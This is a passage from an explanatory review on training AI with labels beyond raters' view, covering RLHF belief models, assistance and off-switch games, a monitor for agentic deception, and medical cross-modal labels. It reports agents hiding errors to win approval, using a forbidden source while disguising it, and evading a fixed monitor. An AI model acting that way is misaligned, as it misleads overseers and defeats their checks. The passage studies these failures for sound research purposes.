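| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Install openly | Discard errors | Discard errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Stop | Install openly | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Install with default log | Stop | Install with default log |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Install with default log | Install with verbose log | Install with default log |

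Modeling the rater's view produced the best policy in three of the four settings. It failed in one CUDA setting because of the ambiguity. The other CUDA setting also had an ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success to luck, so the theory guarantees only the two NumPy results.

They prove that when there is no ambiguity, a slightly wrong model of the rater's beliefs leads to only slightly wrong returns. When there is ambiguity, taking beliefs into account can backfire. In another of their examples, some of the returns that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF would.

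The matrix is the obstacle for sensor data because raters don't have a probability in mind for every recording that could accompany a given video. A pressure pad that takes a thousand readings a second produces ten thousand in a ten-second grasp, so the number of possible recordings is astronomical.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré replace beliefs about whole runs with beliefs about features, such as whether the package works or the grip is firm. Each run has every feature to some degree, and its return is the sum of those degrees, each multiplied by what the human thinks that feature is worth. The human sees only a log or a video and judges the run by how strongly each feature seems to be present.

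This is a more believable account of how people judge, and it can reduce the ambiguity. If "CUDA works" is a single feature, a success has the same value whether or not the agent switched off error messages, which rules out the troublesome 9.4 and 10.6. This requires the developer to be right that the human sees no difference between the two cases.

An ambiguity remains if the rater's impressions do not vary enough. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when feedback determines the returns, and show that a model is complete if the rater's impressions, across everything the rater might see, span all the combinations of features that can occur. For example, a rater might assume that a robot has a firm grip whenever its fingers touch the ball. The ratings then reveal only the combined value of contact and firmness. They fit a reward for firmness as well as they fit a reward for contact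 alone. Video makes this confusion likely because it shows contact much better than force.

Nobody has a list of the features a given rater uses, but Lang and Forré prove that a developer can substitute a larger set of features if it *covers* the rater's own. Roughly, this means that a linear formula can translate the larger set into the rater's features in a way that respects the rater's beliefs. They suggest, but have not tried, finding such a set in the internal representations of large AI models, where other researchers have already used linear maps to pick out concepts people recognize. With an unfamiliar sensor, the model would have to represent both what the sensor picked up and what a person without the sensor would believe. There is no obvious reason a model trained only on radio reflections would learn to represent that person's beliefs.

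### When a helpful assistant hides information

The CUDA agent hides errors because its training rewards approval. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an assistant that wanted what the human wants would still hide anything. In an assistance game, the human and the assistant receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what the payoff depends on.

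Sharing the human's goal removes the assistant's incentive to hide errors. In one example, an assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it does not. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human does not run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a successful install and gets 0.5 on average, so the best assistant reveals its errors.

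Hiding information can also help the human. Emmons and colleagues say that an action *interferes with observations* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and given the human more information. Suppose that someone asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with the other software on the machine. If the assistant cannot send a message but can edit the list, it does best to remove the incompatible versions, so that whichever version the human picks will work.

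A shortened list gives the human less information than a full one if they don't know how the assistant edits lists. But a human who knows the rule learns from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which the full list would not have shown. Emmons and colleagues prove that the human and the assistant can always achieve the best possible result without interference if we judge the assistant's whole policy in this way, rather than each action on its own.

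That proof allows the human to use elaborate strategies. If the human behaves more naturally, the assistant has another reason to interfere, which is to learn what the human wants. Someone choosing between two computers built for ordinary processors reveals nothing about how much they want a graphics processor. An assistant that mislabels one of the computers can learn this from the choice and use it in later decisions.

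Human error is another reason. Suppose one of two settings for a command is useless and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary says which setting is better, and the full manual also says by how much. Emmons and colleagues model a person who picks the better option with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference in expected value. With the summary, the expected difference is always 4, and the person earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, it is 1 or 7, and the average falls to 3.86 because the person makes more mistakes when the difference is small. The gap between the averages is small and depends on the formula, but it shows that more information can leave a person worse off.

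In a simulation with five products, the human saw half of each product's value, and the assistant saw the other half for some of them. The assistant could communicate only by hiding products. When it had no information of its own, every product it hid lowered the average payoff. The more it knew, the more useful it was to hide products, until hiding more of them removed too much of the human's information.

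Emmons and colleagues identify conditions under which an optimal assistant does not need to inform the human by hiding things. One is that the assistant knows nothing the human does not, which is false of an assistant with extra sensors. Another is a free channel through which the assistant can send everything it observes to a human who understands it. An assistant could easily send its raw radio reflections, but the human would not understand them.

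### When the system acts without asking

People can also supervise an agent by keeping the power to stop it. The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the assistant knows. Under that assumption, an assistant that is unsure what the person wants always does best by proposing an action and letting the person allow it or switch the assistant off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, drops that assumption.

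In their example, a person wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has written code for one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. The assistant can run the code at once, ask permission or give up. The person and the assistant get the same payoff, and the four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely.

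| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code would bring −1 on average, and agree on 2.0, where it would bring +2. The average payoff is then 1. The two can do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The person still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, but refusing now prevents the −5 without also blocking the +3. This raises the average payoff to 1.75, the most they can achieve.

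So even a perfectly helpful assistant sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational person. Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal if the assistant has no useful information beyond the person's, and that never asking is optimal if the person has none beyond the assistant's. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three operating-system versions, the assistant does best to ask every time if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the full number, the assistant does best to ask about only one of the two kinds of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send a short message can also make it ask less often, although always asking becomes optimal once it can communicate everything it observed.

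If the payoffs are right, nobody loses by this, because each change raises or maintains the person's payoff. But the payoffs may leave out something the person cares about, in which case the refusals that the assistant bypasses were a safeguard. The model is also very simple, with one decision, free advice and a rational human. An assistant whose sensors reveal much more than the person can perceive is close to the extreme where never asking is optimal, so a developer who wants it to ask anyway may have to accept a lower payoff.

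### A monitor that reads the whole record

A more direct remedy is to have somebody read what the rater did not. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that belief models need a list of possible beliefs, which nobody can write for an agent that works in free-form language. They instead train a second AI model, the monitor, to read the complete record of the agent's actions and point out deception. A third model, the verifier, does not learn during training and decides whether each accusation holds up. The agent receives

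R_obs − λV,

where R_obs is the rating based on the partial view, V is the verifier's score and λ sets the size of the penalty. The monitor receives V, so it earns more by exposing deception that the verifier can confirm.

An ideal verifier gives the monitor +c for correctly exposing a deception, 0 for correctly reporting that there was none, and −c for anything else, including a false accusation or a missed deception. In an equilibrium of this game, the monitor gives its best answer to every possible record, and the agent does as well as it can against that monitor. Li and colleagues prove that with this verifier, every equilibrium has an honest agent and an accurate monitor. The proof assumes that some honest policy is among the truly best ones, and that the expected penalty for each dishonest policy exceeds what that policy gains from misleading the rater.

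A fallible verifier can be enough if its expected score is always off by less than c/2. Without errors, the right report on any record earns at least c more than a wrong one. An error of ε can lower the right report's score by ε and raise a wrong one's by ε, which leaves a gap of at least c − 2ε. If c − 2ε is positive, the monitor still scores highest by giving the right report. The penalties must also remain large enough after allowing for the errors.

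To limit errors, Li and colleagues require each accusation to name the suspicious behavior, quote evidence and explain the connection. An ordinary text search checks that the quotations appear in the record. The verifier then assesses whether the quotations support the accusation.

They tested the method on three small language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the agents answered questions by searching and had access to a forbidden source that held the correct answers. After training for task success alone, all three agents used the forbidden source on more than 99% of questions, and on 5–15% they also passed off the result as an ordinary search. After training with the monitor, they used it on almost none and answered 38–47% of the questions correctly without it. In a role-playing task, where agents had to admit mistakes or bad motives, they deceived the user in 6–9% of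 cases, compared with 18–60% under the best alternative method for each model. GPT-5.6 Sol judged those cases, and its verdicts matched people's on 93.3% of a sample of 480.

The monitor had to keep learning. With a fixed monitor, deception in the role-playing task fell at first and then rose sharply as the agent found wording that the monitor did not flag. Without the text search, the verifier approved about half of the monitor's invalid claims, and the agent went back to using the forbidden source on nearly every question. The monitor did not need to be as capable as the agent. A monitor with 3 billion parameters policed the largest agent about as well as one of the agent's own size.

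The three verifiers that used the full method had measured errors of 0.18c to 0.49c, all under the limit of 0.5c. But these figures come from average error rates, and the theorem requires the limit to hold for every possible record. A verifier with a low average error can still exceed the limit on some records. If it always rejects correct accusations about one kind of deception, its error there is 2c, four times the limit, and a monitor trained to score highly will learn not to make those accusations.

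Blind spots of this kind are more likely with raw sensor data, because the method depends on a record that the monitor and the verifier can read. In these experiments, the rater saw only the result, but the record stated in words which source the agent had used, so reading it was enough to learn what the rater could not see. The record of a robot's grasp might be ten thousand pressure readings. A text search can confirm that the monitor quoted a reading correctly, but someone still has to know whether that much pressure will hold the ball.

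Current models are poor at this. Even with a written summary of the glove's pressure readings, the models that Zeng and colleagues tested were wrong at least 31% of the time when video could not settle the question. By Li and colleagues' method, a verifier with that error rate would have an error of about 0.63c, which is over the limit. This comparison is only rough because the tasks differ so much. A better summary might reduce the error, but whoever or whatever writes it determines what the monitor can find. For example, the monitor cannot quote the moment when the grip slipped if the summary leaves it out.

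## Retinal photographs relabeled with a depth scan

When labelers cannot judge something from the images they have, developers can sometimes take the labels from a better instrument. In *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2020) did this for diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the center of the retina that is a major cause of vision loss in people with diabetes. They trained a system to detect the disease from ordinary photographs of the eye alone, using labels from depth scans. It caught as much of the disease as specialists who judged the same photographs, with less than half as many false alarms.

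### Why graders look for yellow spots

The macula is the central part of the retina, and the fovea, a small pit at its center, provides the sharpest vision. Diabetes can damage blood vessels so that they leak fluid into the macula and thicken it. A retinal camera faces the retina head-on, so the swelling extends toward the camera and barely changes the picture. Raters had the same trouble judging the distance between the robot hand and the ball.

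Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected light to produce a cross-section of the retina, from which a doctor can measure its thickness. The scanners cost too much for most programs that screen everyone with diabetes annually. Pairs of photographs taken from slightly different positions also reveal depth, but screening programs stopped using them because they take time and expertise, as *A health economic pilot study comparing two diabetic retinopathy screening strategies* explains. Graders now check single photographs for signs that often accompany swelling, mainly hard exudates (yellow deposits of fat) near the fovea.

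These signs are often misleading. Mackenzie, Schmermer and colleagues (2011), in *SDOCT Imaging to Identify Macular Pathology in Patients Diagnosed with Diabetic Maculopathy*, scanned 311 patients whom a London screening service had flagged from photographs. The scans showed edema in 38.3% of them and no edema in 42.1%. The rest had borderline scans, other eye conditions or other outcomes. (Varadarajan and colleagues cite this audit as finding edema in 42% of patients with exudates. That figure is really the share without edema, and graders had flagged some of the patients for other signs.)

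Graders also miss macular swelling. HealthDay's *Prevalence of diabetic macular edema varies by test* (2016) describes how Yu Wang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins compared photographs and OCT scans of 246 eyes. The scans showed edema in 21.1% of the eyes. Graders using the photographs diagnosed it in 61.4% under one survey's definition and 28.5% under another's. The second definition was stricter and reduced false alarms from 58.2% to 18.0% of the eyes without edema, but the percentages imply that it also raised missed cases from about 27% to about 33% of the eyes with edema.

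An eye can have either swelling or exudates without the other, so every grader who relies on exudates to detect swelling gets the same eyes wrong.

### Training on labels from the scan

Varadarajan and colleagues used photographs and OCT scans of the same eyes from a hospital in Bangkok. Two doctors, supervised by retinal specialists, measured the thickness of the retina at the center of the fovea on each scan. If it was at least 250 micrometers (a quarter of a millimeter), they labeled the eye as having edema. The researchers then attached that label to the photograph. This is a cross-modal label, one made from one sensor's data and attached to another sensor's recording of the same thing. (Other projects have taken labels from patients' reports of pain, or from CT scans made with a contrast dye.)

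A neural network learned to predict the labels from 6,039 photographs of 4,035 patients. It never received the scans, so a clinic with only a camera could use it. The researchers compared the network with three retinal specialists on 1,033 photographs from 697 other patients, setting its cut-off to match the specialists' sensitivity. They also compared it with trained screening graders on 990 photographs from the United States.

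| Test set and judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flagged eyes that had edema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangkok, network | 85% | 80% | 61% |
| Bangkok, three specialists | 82–85% | 45–50% | 36–38% |
| United States, network | 57% | 91% | 35% |
| United States, graders | 55% | 79% | 18% |

In the Bangkok test set, 27.2% of the eyes had edema. At that rate, among 1,000 eyes, the network would correctly flag about 231 and wrongly flag about 146. A specialist with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 45% would correctly flag about 228 and wrongly flag about 400. Lowering the network's cut-off to match the specialists' specificity raised its sensitivity to 96%. The cases of edema that the network missed were also more often borderline. The retina was less than 275 micrometers thick in 35% of them, compared with 17% of those the specialists missed.

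On the American photographs, the network and the graders both missed more than 40% of the edema cases, although both had higher specificity than in Bangkok. The American and Bangkok results are hard to compare because the American clinics used a different camera, scanner and definition of edema, and only 7.8% of the American eyes had edema. The network still did better than the graders on the same images.

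Another group obtained a similar result with photographs from two drug trials. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology, the group trained its system on most of a set of 17,997 photographs, and the system predicted whether the central retina was thicker than 250 micrometers with an AUC of 0.97.

### What the specialists' labels would have taught

Like the dentists' labels, labels from people who graded the photographs would have pushed the network to ignore faint signs of disease that people miss. The OCT labels rewarded the network for learning those signs, even though the photographs were the same.

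Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation*, compare the same type of network trained on the same photographs with each kind of label. The network predicted edema with an AUC of 0.74 when its labels came from people who graded the photographs, and 0.85 when they came from people who graded the scans. The presence or absence of exudates alone also gives an AUC of 0.74, so the network trained on photograph grades had apparently learned little beyond the graders' rule.

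Measured against the scans, the network trained on scans was right 81% of the time and the specialist in the example above 56%. Testing the network against the specialists' judgments would have hidden this advantage. That specialist flags about 63% of the Bangkok photographs and the network about 38%, so they must disagree on at least 25%. The network could therefore score no more than 75% against that specialist, well below what a copy of the specialist would score.

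Consulting more specialists would not have helped much, since the three in Bangkok had nearly the same error rates. *Current status and future trends of clinical diagnoses via image-based deep learning* describes an earlier system, by Gulshan and colleagues, that looked for diabetic eye disease, including edema, in photographs. On two test sets, it closely matched the majority verdict of at least seven ophthalmologists, with a sensitivity of 87–90% and a specificity of about 98%. The ophthalmologists had also graded flat photographs, so their agreement was weak evidence about swelling.

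### The scan also needs a threshold

OCT measures retinal thickness, but someone still has to decide what thickness counts as abnormal. Wong, Tsang and colleagues (2017), in *Are we making good use of our public resources?*, examined scans of 352 eyes that graders in Hong Kong had flagged. Of these, 13.4% had a central thickness of at least 300 micrometers, but 42.9% had at least one visible sign of edema, such as a pocket of fluid. The screening program's false-alarm rate was therefore 86.6% or 57.1%, depending on the definition. Wong and colleagues prefer the thickness rule because the major treatment trials selected patients by thickness, so there is less evidence that treating thinner retinas helps.

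The threshold also depends on the machine. Older scanners measure down to a different layer of the retina, so 250 micrometers on an older scanner corresponds to roughly 290–313 on a newer one. In Bangkok, the doctors placed the measuring line by hand, and a senior specialist checked only 5% of the patients. Errors in these measurements would affect both the training and test labels. The threshold seems to matter less for this result, since the network did as well or better when the researchers raised the threshold to 280 or 300 micrometers without retraining the network.

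The choice of patients is a more serious limit. They had come to a specialist retina clinic, and the researchers excluded eyes that had already been treated or had certain other diseases. Edema is much rarer in ordinary screening. If it affects 3% of eyes and the network keeps its sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 80%, only about 12% of the eyes it flags will have edema, compared with 61% in Bangkok. The figure for the specialist in the example would be under 5%.

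### Tests in other clinics

Many of the same researchers later built a stronger version and tested it more widely (Liu, Ali and colleagues, 2022, *Deep learning to detect optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema*). They trained it on almost 1.17 million pairs of photographs and scans. About 99% of the pairs came from a London eye hospital, where another AI system had measured the fluid in the scans, so most of the labels no longer required a person to read the scan.

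They tested the system on 673 photographs from Australia, India and Thailand, all of eyes with at least mild diabetic damage. It had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 80%, compared with 70% and 59% for expert graders. In Thailand, however, its specificity was 66%, compared with 78% for the graders, though this difference was not statistically significant. It found all 26 eyes with edema there, while the graders found 77% of them.

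The 2020 version's AUC fell from 0.89 in the original Bangkok test to 0.80 across the three countries and 0.73 in Australia. OCT labels had captured what graders couldn't see in the photographs, but a network trained at one hospital still didn't transfer well to others. The new version reached 0.88 across the three countries and 0.86 in Australia.

In London, Liu and colleagues used the new system to recheck 698 eyes of patients whom screeners had referred for suspected edema. It found all 37 eyes that had edema and reduced the false alarms from 661 to 129. This was an easier test because these patients attended the hospital that supplied most of the training data. In India, they took an existing screening system trained on exudate labels and replaced only its edema detector. The system's specificity for sight-threatening disease rose from 60% to 69%, and its sensitivity barely changed.

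All of these tests used stored images, and Liu and colleagues called for trials with new patients. In 2026, the trade magazine Retina Today still said that screening from photographs needed such trials. It described a newer photograph-only system by Bressler and colleagues with an AUC of 0.962, but said the system probably works by finding hard exudates. If so, it will tend to miss swollen eyes without hard exudates.

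Where a scanner is available, clinics can scan the patients whom graders flag. *An AI-Based OCT System to Detect Diabetic Macular Edema* (Zhang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this approach with 276 patients in Hong Kong. Under the usual procedure, 69.1% of referrals were for patients without edema. When ophthalmologists also had an AI system's report on an OCT scan, the figure fell to 24.1%, and they missed no cases. The referral decisions were hypothetical because, for ethical reasons, every patient eventually saw a specialist. In an earlier part of the study, the AI system detected edema in scans with 98.8% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, well above what Liu and colleagues achieved from photographs in their three-country test.

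### Finding the cue that specialists missed

The 2020 network evidently used something in the photographs that specialists did not. To locate it, Varadarajan and colleagues blacked out everything outside a circle in each photograph and trained new networks on what remained. They measured each circle's radius in widths of the optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. When the circle was centered on the fovea, a radius of a quarter of a disc width was enough for an AUC of 0.75. With a radius of one disc width, the AUC exceeded 0.85, about as good as with the whole photograph. Circles centered on the optic disc needed a radius of 2.5 disc widths before the AUC passed 0.8. The useful signal was therefore around the fovea, but these experiments could not show what it looked like.

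Narayanaswamy and colleagues looked for the signal by training two image-editing networks. One turned photographs of swollen eyes into photographs that resembled healthy ones, and the other did the reverse. Training required that editing a photograph one way and then back nearly restore the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The researchers repeated each edit up to four times to exaggerate its effect. They also ran the edited photographs through a separately trained edema classifier. Its predictions shifted in the expected direction, so the edits had changed something the classifier used.

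Adding edema consistently added exudates, as expected, and brightened the fovea, while removing edema darkened it. The change in brightness was too subtle to notice after one edit, even though one edit often changed the classifier's prediction.

To check the finding, the researchers drew ten concentric circles around the fovea and recorded the average red, green and blue values inside each. A simple classifier using only these 30 numbers reached an AUC of 0.76. Adding whether exudates were present raised the AUC to 0.82, close to the full network's 0.85. Most of the network's advantage over exudates alone therefore came from the average color around the fovea, which a person can easily describe.

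Narayanaswamy and colleagues suggest that swelling changes the shape of the foveal pit and so changes how it reflects light, but they say this still needs testing on paired photographs and scans. They doubt that people can gauge such small differences by eye, and did not test whether clinicians could learn to use the cue. Software that measures brightness around the fovea might be more practical, but other things can also darken a photograph. Liu and colleagues suspect that some of their system's errors came from poor contrast or from shadows over the macula, which can occur when the pupil has not opened wide enough.

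## Knee X-rays trained on patients' reported pain

An OCT scanner can measure the swelling that graders try to judge from a photograph, but no instrument measures pain. Researchers who doubted radiologists' grades of knee X-rays therefore used patients' own reports to train a network to predict how much each knee hurt. Its predictions accounted for far more of the difference in pain between Black and other patients than the grades did. It is harder to establish whether the network found damage that the grades leave out.

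### What the standard grade records

Osteoarthritis wears away the cartilage in a joint and changes the bone around it. Doctors usually describe its severity in the knee with the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Cartilage does not show on an ordinary X-ray, so doctors judge how much has been lost from the width of the space between the bones. They also look for bony spurs, hardened bone and misshapen bone ends. Grade 2, for example, means definite spurs and possible narrowing of the space.

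*Radiological Assessment of Osteo-Arthrosis* (Kellgren and Lawrence, 1957) introduced the scale after Kellgren found that doctors disagreed widely about X-rays of hands. The work grew out of research on rheumatism among English coal miners, according to *Classifications in Brief* (Kohn, Sassoon and Fernando, 2016). For knees, two readers' grades had a correlation of 0.83, and later studies reported agreement between 0.51 and 0.89.

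Readers can agree closely on a grade that describes the joint poorly. When surgeons looked inside knees with a camera, the damage they saw had a correlation of only 0.30 to 0.42 with the grade, depending on the X-ray view. The scale has no grade for a knee with a narrowed joint space but no bone spurs, and it ignores the joint behind the kneecap, so readers who apply it correctly all leave out the same things. These omissions can affect treatment, because some insurers require the grade before they approve a knee replacement.

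### Two explanations for unequal pain

The grade predicts pain poorly. In the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of 4,796 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at risk of it, some people with grade 0 reported severe pain and some with grade 4 reported none. Black patients and patients with less money or education also tend to report more pain than others with the same grade.

One explanation is that causes outside the knee, such as stress or isolation, make the same damage hurt more. The other is that these patients have damage that the grade does not record, which is plausible because the scale was developed in white British populations. The first favors psychological and social support, while the second favors physical therapy, medication or surgery.

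Factors outside the knee, such as a physically demanding job, can damage the knee itself. *Socioeconomic Status and the Experience of Pain* (Cutler, Meara and Stewart, 2020) found that physically demanding work and obesity each explained about a third of the difference in knee pain between education levels, while psychological traits explained little.

### Training on the patient's answer

Pierson and colleagues tested the second explanation in a study published in Nature Medicine in 2021. They used X-rays taken at five visits over four years from 4,172 participants in the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Participants answered questions about pain in each knee during activities such as straightening it fully. Each knee received a score from 0 to 100 based on these answers, with lower scores for worse pain. Black participants scored 10.6 points lower on average than the other participants, 97% of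 whom were white.

The researchers developed the network on X-rays from 2,877 patients and kept those from the other 1,295 for testing. They split the data by patient because X-rays of the same knee taken a year apart look alike. If they had split it by image, the network could have recognized a knee from training and repeated that patient's pain score.

The network received an X-ray of both knees and predicted the pain score for one of them. To steer it toward medically meaningful patterns, the researchers also trained it to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists had recorded, as secondary targets.

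As a check, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict only the grade, and its predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in grades. A conventional project might have stopped at this network, which reproduced the grade along with its omissions.

On the test patients, the network trained on pain accounted for 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. Pain scores had a standard deviation of 16.2 points, so these percentages imply a typical error of about 14.8 points for the network and 15.4 for the grade. Neither predicts a particular patient's pain accurately, but a weak predictor for individuals can still explain much of a difference between group averages.

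### How much of the gap each measure explains

Pierson and colleagues compared the pain of Black and other patients after adjusting for severity, first as measured by the grade and then as measured by the network. They converted each grade into the pain score it predicts, which put both measures on the same scale. They then fitted a linear regression, a formula that here predicts pain from severity and group. The gap that remains after the adjustment is

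gap left = G − b × d,

where G is the original gap and d is the gap between the groups' average predicted pain. The slope b is the number of points of actual pain that go with each point of predicted pain within a group. The share explained is b × d / G.

Suppose the original gap is 10 points and b is 1. If the grades predict a gap of 1 point, 9 points remain and they explain 10% of the gap. If the network predicts a gap of 4 points, 6 remain and it explains 40%. The real figures were close to these.

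| Groups compared | Original gap | Left after adjusting for grade | Left after adjusting for network | Explained by grade | Explained by network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Income below $50,000 and above | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

For the racial gap, the 95% confidence intervals were 3–16% for the grade and 33–56% for the network.

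The network's advantage did not come from its finer scale. When the researchers sorted its predictions into five levels of the same sizes as the grades, the levels matched the grade for only 49% of knees but explained 4.5 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did. Better images did not help the radiologists much. Among the 22% of observations that included an MRI scan, radiologists' MRI scores explained 2% of the racial gap and the network explained 52%.

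The features that radiologists had recorded did not account for the advantage, since the network's predictions were just as strongly related to pain after adjusting for them. This check is weaker for mild cases, because radiologists recorded most of these features only in people who reached grade 2 in at least one knee, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. The network might therefore have detected some ordinary bone spurs that nobody had recorded.

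They also trained the network on four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, the network explained 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. But all five sites belonged to the same study, and Pierson and colleagues called for tests on independent populations. Such tests were rare in this field. *Use of machine learning in osteoarthritis research*, a review of 46 papers, found that 46% used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative and only 7% included a test on outside data.

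### Is the pain in the knee?

Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, said in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) that "the pain is, in fact, in the knee, not somewhere else". He argued that an AI system could not otherwise have found it in an X-ray. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) reasoned similarly in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*. They trained another network on the same collection of X-rays, and it accounted for 14% of the variation in pain. They treated the part of pain that a network can predict from an image as a minimum for the part that comes from the knee's structure.

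Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed how this reasoning can fail. They trained models on X-rays from the collection to predict whether people avoided beer or refried beans, and the models were surprisingly accurate. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quotes them as saying that the models were "not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer". The models had found shortcuts, patterns that an algorithm detects easily but that can mislead people about what it has learned. A knee X-ray evidently contains clues about the person or the circumstances of the visit, and a model can use any clue that correlates with pain to predict it.

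Race is an important possible clue, because other models can recognize it in X-rays. Suppose the network in the numerical example adds 2 points to its predicted pain whenever it recognizes a Black patient. The predicted gap rises from 4 points to 6, and the share explained rises from 40% to 60%, although the network has learned nothing more about knees. Pierson and colleagues found that the predictions still tracked pain after adjusting for race, income and education, so the network had learned more than race. But a network that also added 2 points to every Black patient's prediction would pass this check, because the addition doesn't change how well the predictions track pain among Black patients.

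Pierson and colleagues ran another experiment that gives a better idea of how much race recognition could matter. They retrained the network without any Black patients, so that it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. It still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, or roughly 20%. Five networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients explained 4.9 times as much on average, or a little over 40%. Diverse data may have improved the network's measure of severity, as they concluded, but learning to recognize race could also have produced the improvement. About half of the explained share is therefore hard to attribute to race recognition, and the other half could come from either race recognition or a better measure of severity.

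Some evidence suggests that the predictions reflect physical damage. Knees predicted to be more painful were more likely to be severely painful at later visits, even after adjusting for pain at the first visit. Their grades also worsened slightly more, which indicates a change in the joint itself. When the researchers covered different parts of an X-ray, hiding the joint space and its surroundings changed the prediction most.

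The researchers could not, however, identify the feature the network was using. With the retinal photographs, researchers traced much of that network's advantage to color around the fovea, which other people can measure and test. Nobody can yet do this for the knee. Comparing a person's two knees would help, because the person's race, income and weight are the same for both. If the network could tell which knee hurt more, those characteristics could not be the reason.

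### Choosing what to predict

Patients' pain scores also contain errors. Two people may describe the same sensation differently, and stress may make the same damage hurt more. Grote and Keeling (2022) object in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* that Pierson and colleagues assume a cause inside the knee without giving a causal explanation. They also note that the study uses the pain score as its ground truth.

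A noisy target can still be better for training than a more consistent one. Let t be the quantity that developers want a system to learn, such as damage that causes pain. Let y be the target they can record, and let e be the error, y − t. With enough data, a network trained to minimize squared error learns the average of y among cases with the same input x:

E[y | x] = E[t | x] + E[e | x].

If the error is unrelated to the input, the last term is a constant and does not affect how the network ranks cases. If the error can be predicted from the input, the network learns it too, as when a radiologist's grade omits damage that shows on the X-ray. Much of the error in a pain score, however, comes from things that show on an X-ray only indirectly or not at all. Error that can't be predicted from the X-ray tends to average out over thousands of patients, but the network can still learn the rest,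 perhaps through signs of race or body weight.

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues described a US health-care algorithm with a harmful choice of target. It was supposed to identify patients who needed extra care, but it predicted their medical costs. Black patients often received less care than equally sick white patients and so cost less. If two equally sick patients cost $10,000 and $7,000, an algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second as less needy. The error in the target depended on access to care, and patients' records contain many clues about that access. Balagopalan and colleagues write that using past spending as a proxy for need further disadvantaged Black patients.

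Costs and pain scores are both recorded outcomes, not experts' opinions, so using an outcome as the target is not enough to make it fair. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend outcomes such as death or reported pain over agreement with clinicians. They also write that the network trained on pain eliminated racial disparities in X-ray assessment. This overstates the result, because more than half of the racial gap in pain remained after adjusting for the network's predictions.

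Developers can remove some errors by choosing the outcome more carefully. *Machine learning models for clinical and structural knee osteoarthritis prediction* describes models by Guan and colleagues that predict whether a person's pain will worsen by at least 9 points over 48 months. A habit of giving high scores affects both visits, so it largely cancels out, but the effect of a change in stress between the visits would not.

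The right training target also depends on the decision the network will inform. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that makes a knee eligible for replacement if it is severely painful and has a grade of at least 3. Replacing the grade with the network's severity level raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%, while the total number of knees rated severe stayed the same. The simulation did not show whether the newly eligible patients would benefit from surgery.

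More recent data from another hospital system suggest that such patients do get fewer operations. *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) sorted 20,030 patients at Emory in the United States into three groups by age, grade, pain and other illnesses. One group, which was 54% Black, had more pain than its grades would suggest. Another, which was 29% Black, had worse grades and much less pain. The group with more pain had knee replacements at a lower rate than the other, even after adjusting for grade, pain, age, sex and race. The study does not show whether the extra pain came from the knee, and its grades came from an AI system that may miss the same things the scale leaves out.

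The most useful target for a surgeon would be how much pain an operation relieves. Hospitals can record that only for patients who have the operation, and the grade influences who has it. The data that could show whether surgery helps patients with severe pain and a low grade therefore probably includes few of them.

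## Tumors on CT scans that radiologists do not see

Cancer has a firmer reference standard than pain. A pathologist can examine the tissue under a microscope, and a tumor too faint to see on one scan often becomes obvious on a later one. Developers can label the original scan with either result, even if no radiologist could have provided that label at the time. Several groups have done this for pancreatic cancer, and their systems now flag scans that look normal to experts, leaving doctors to decide whether to act.

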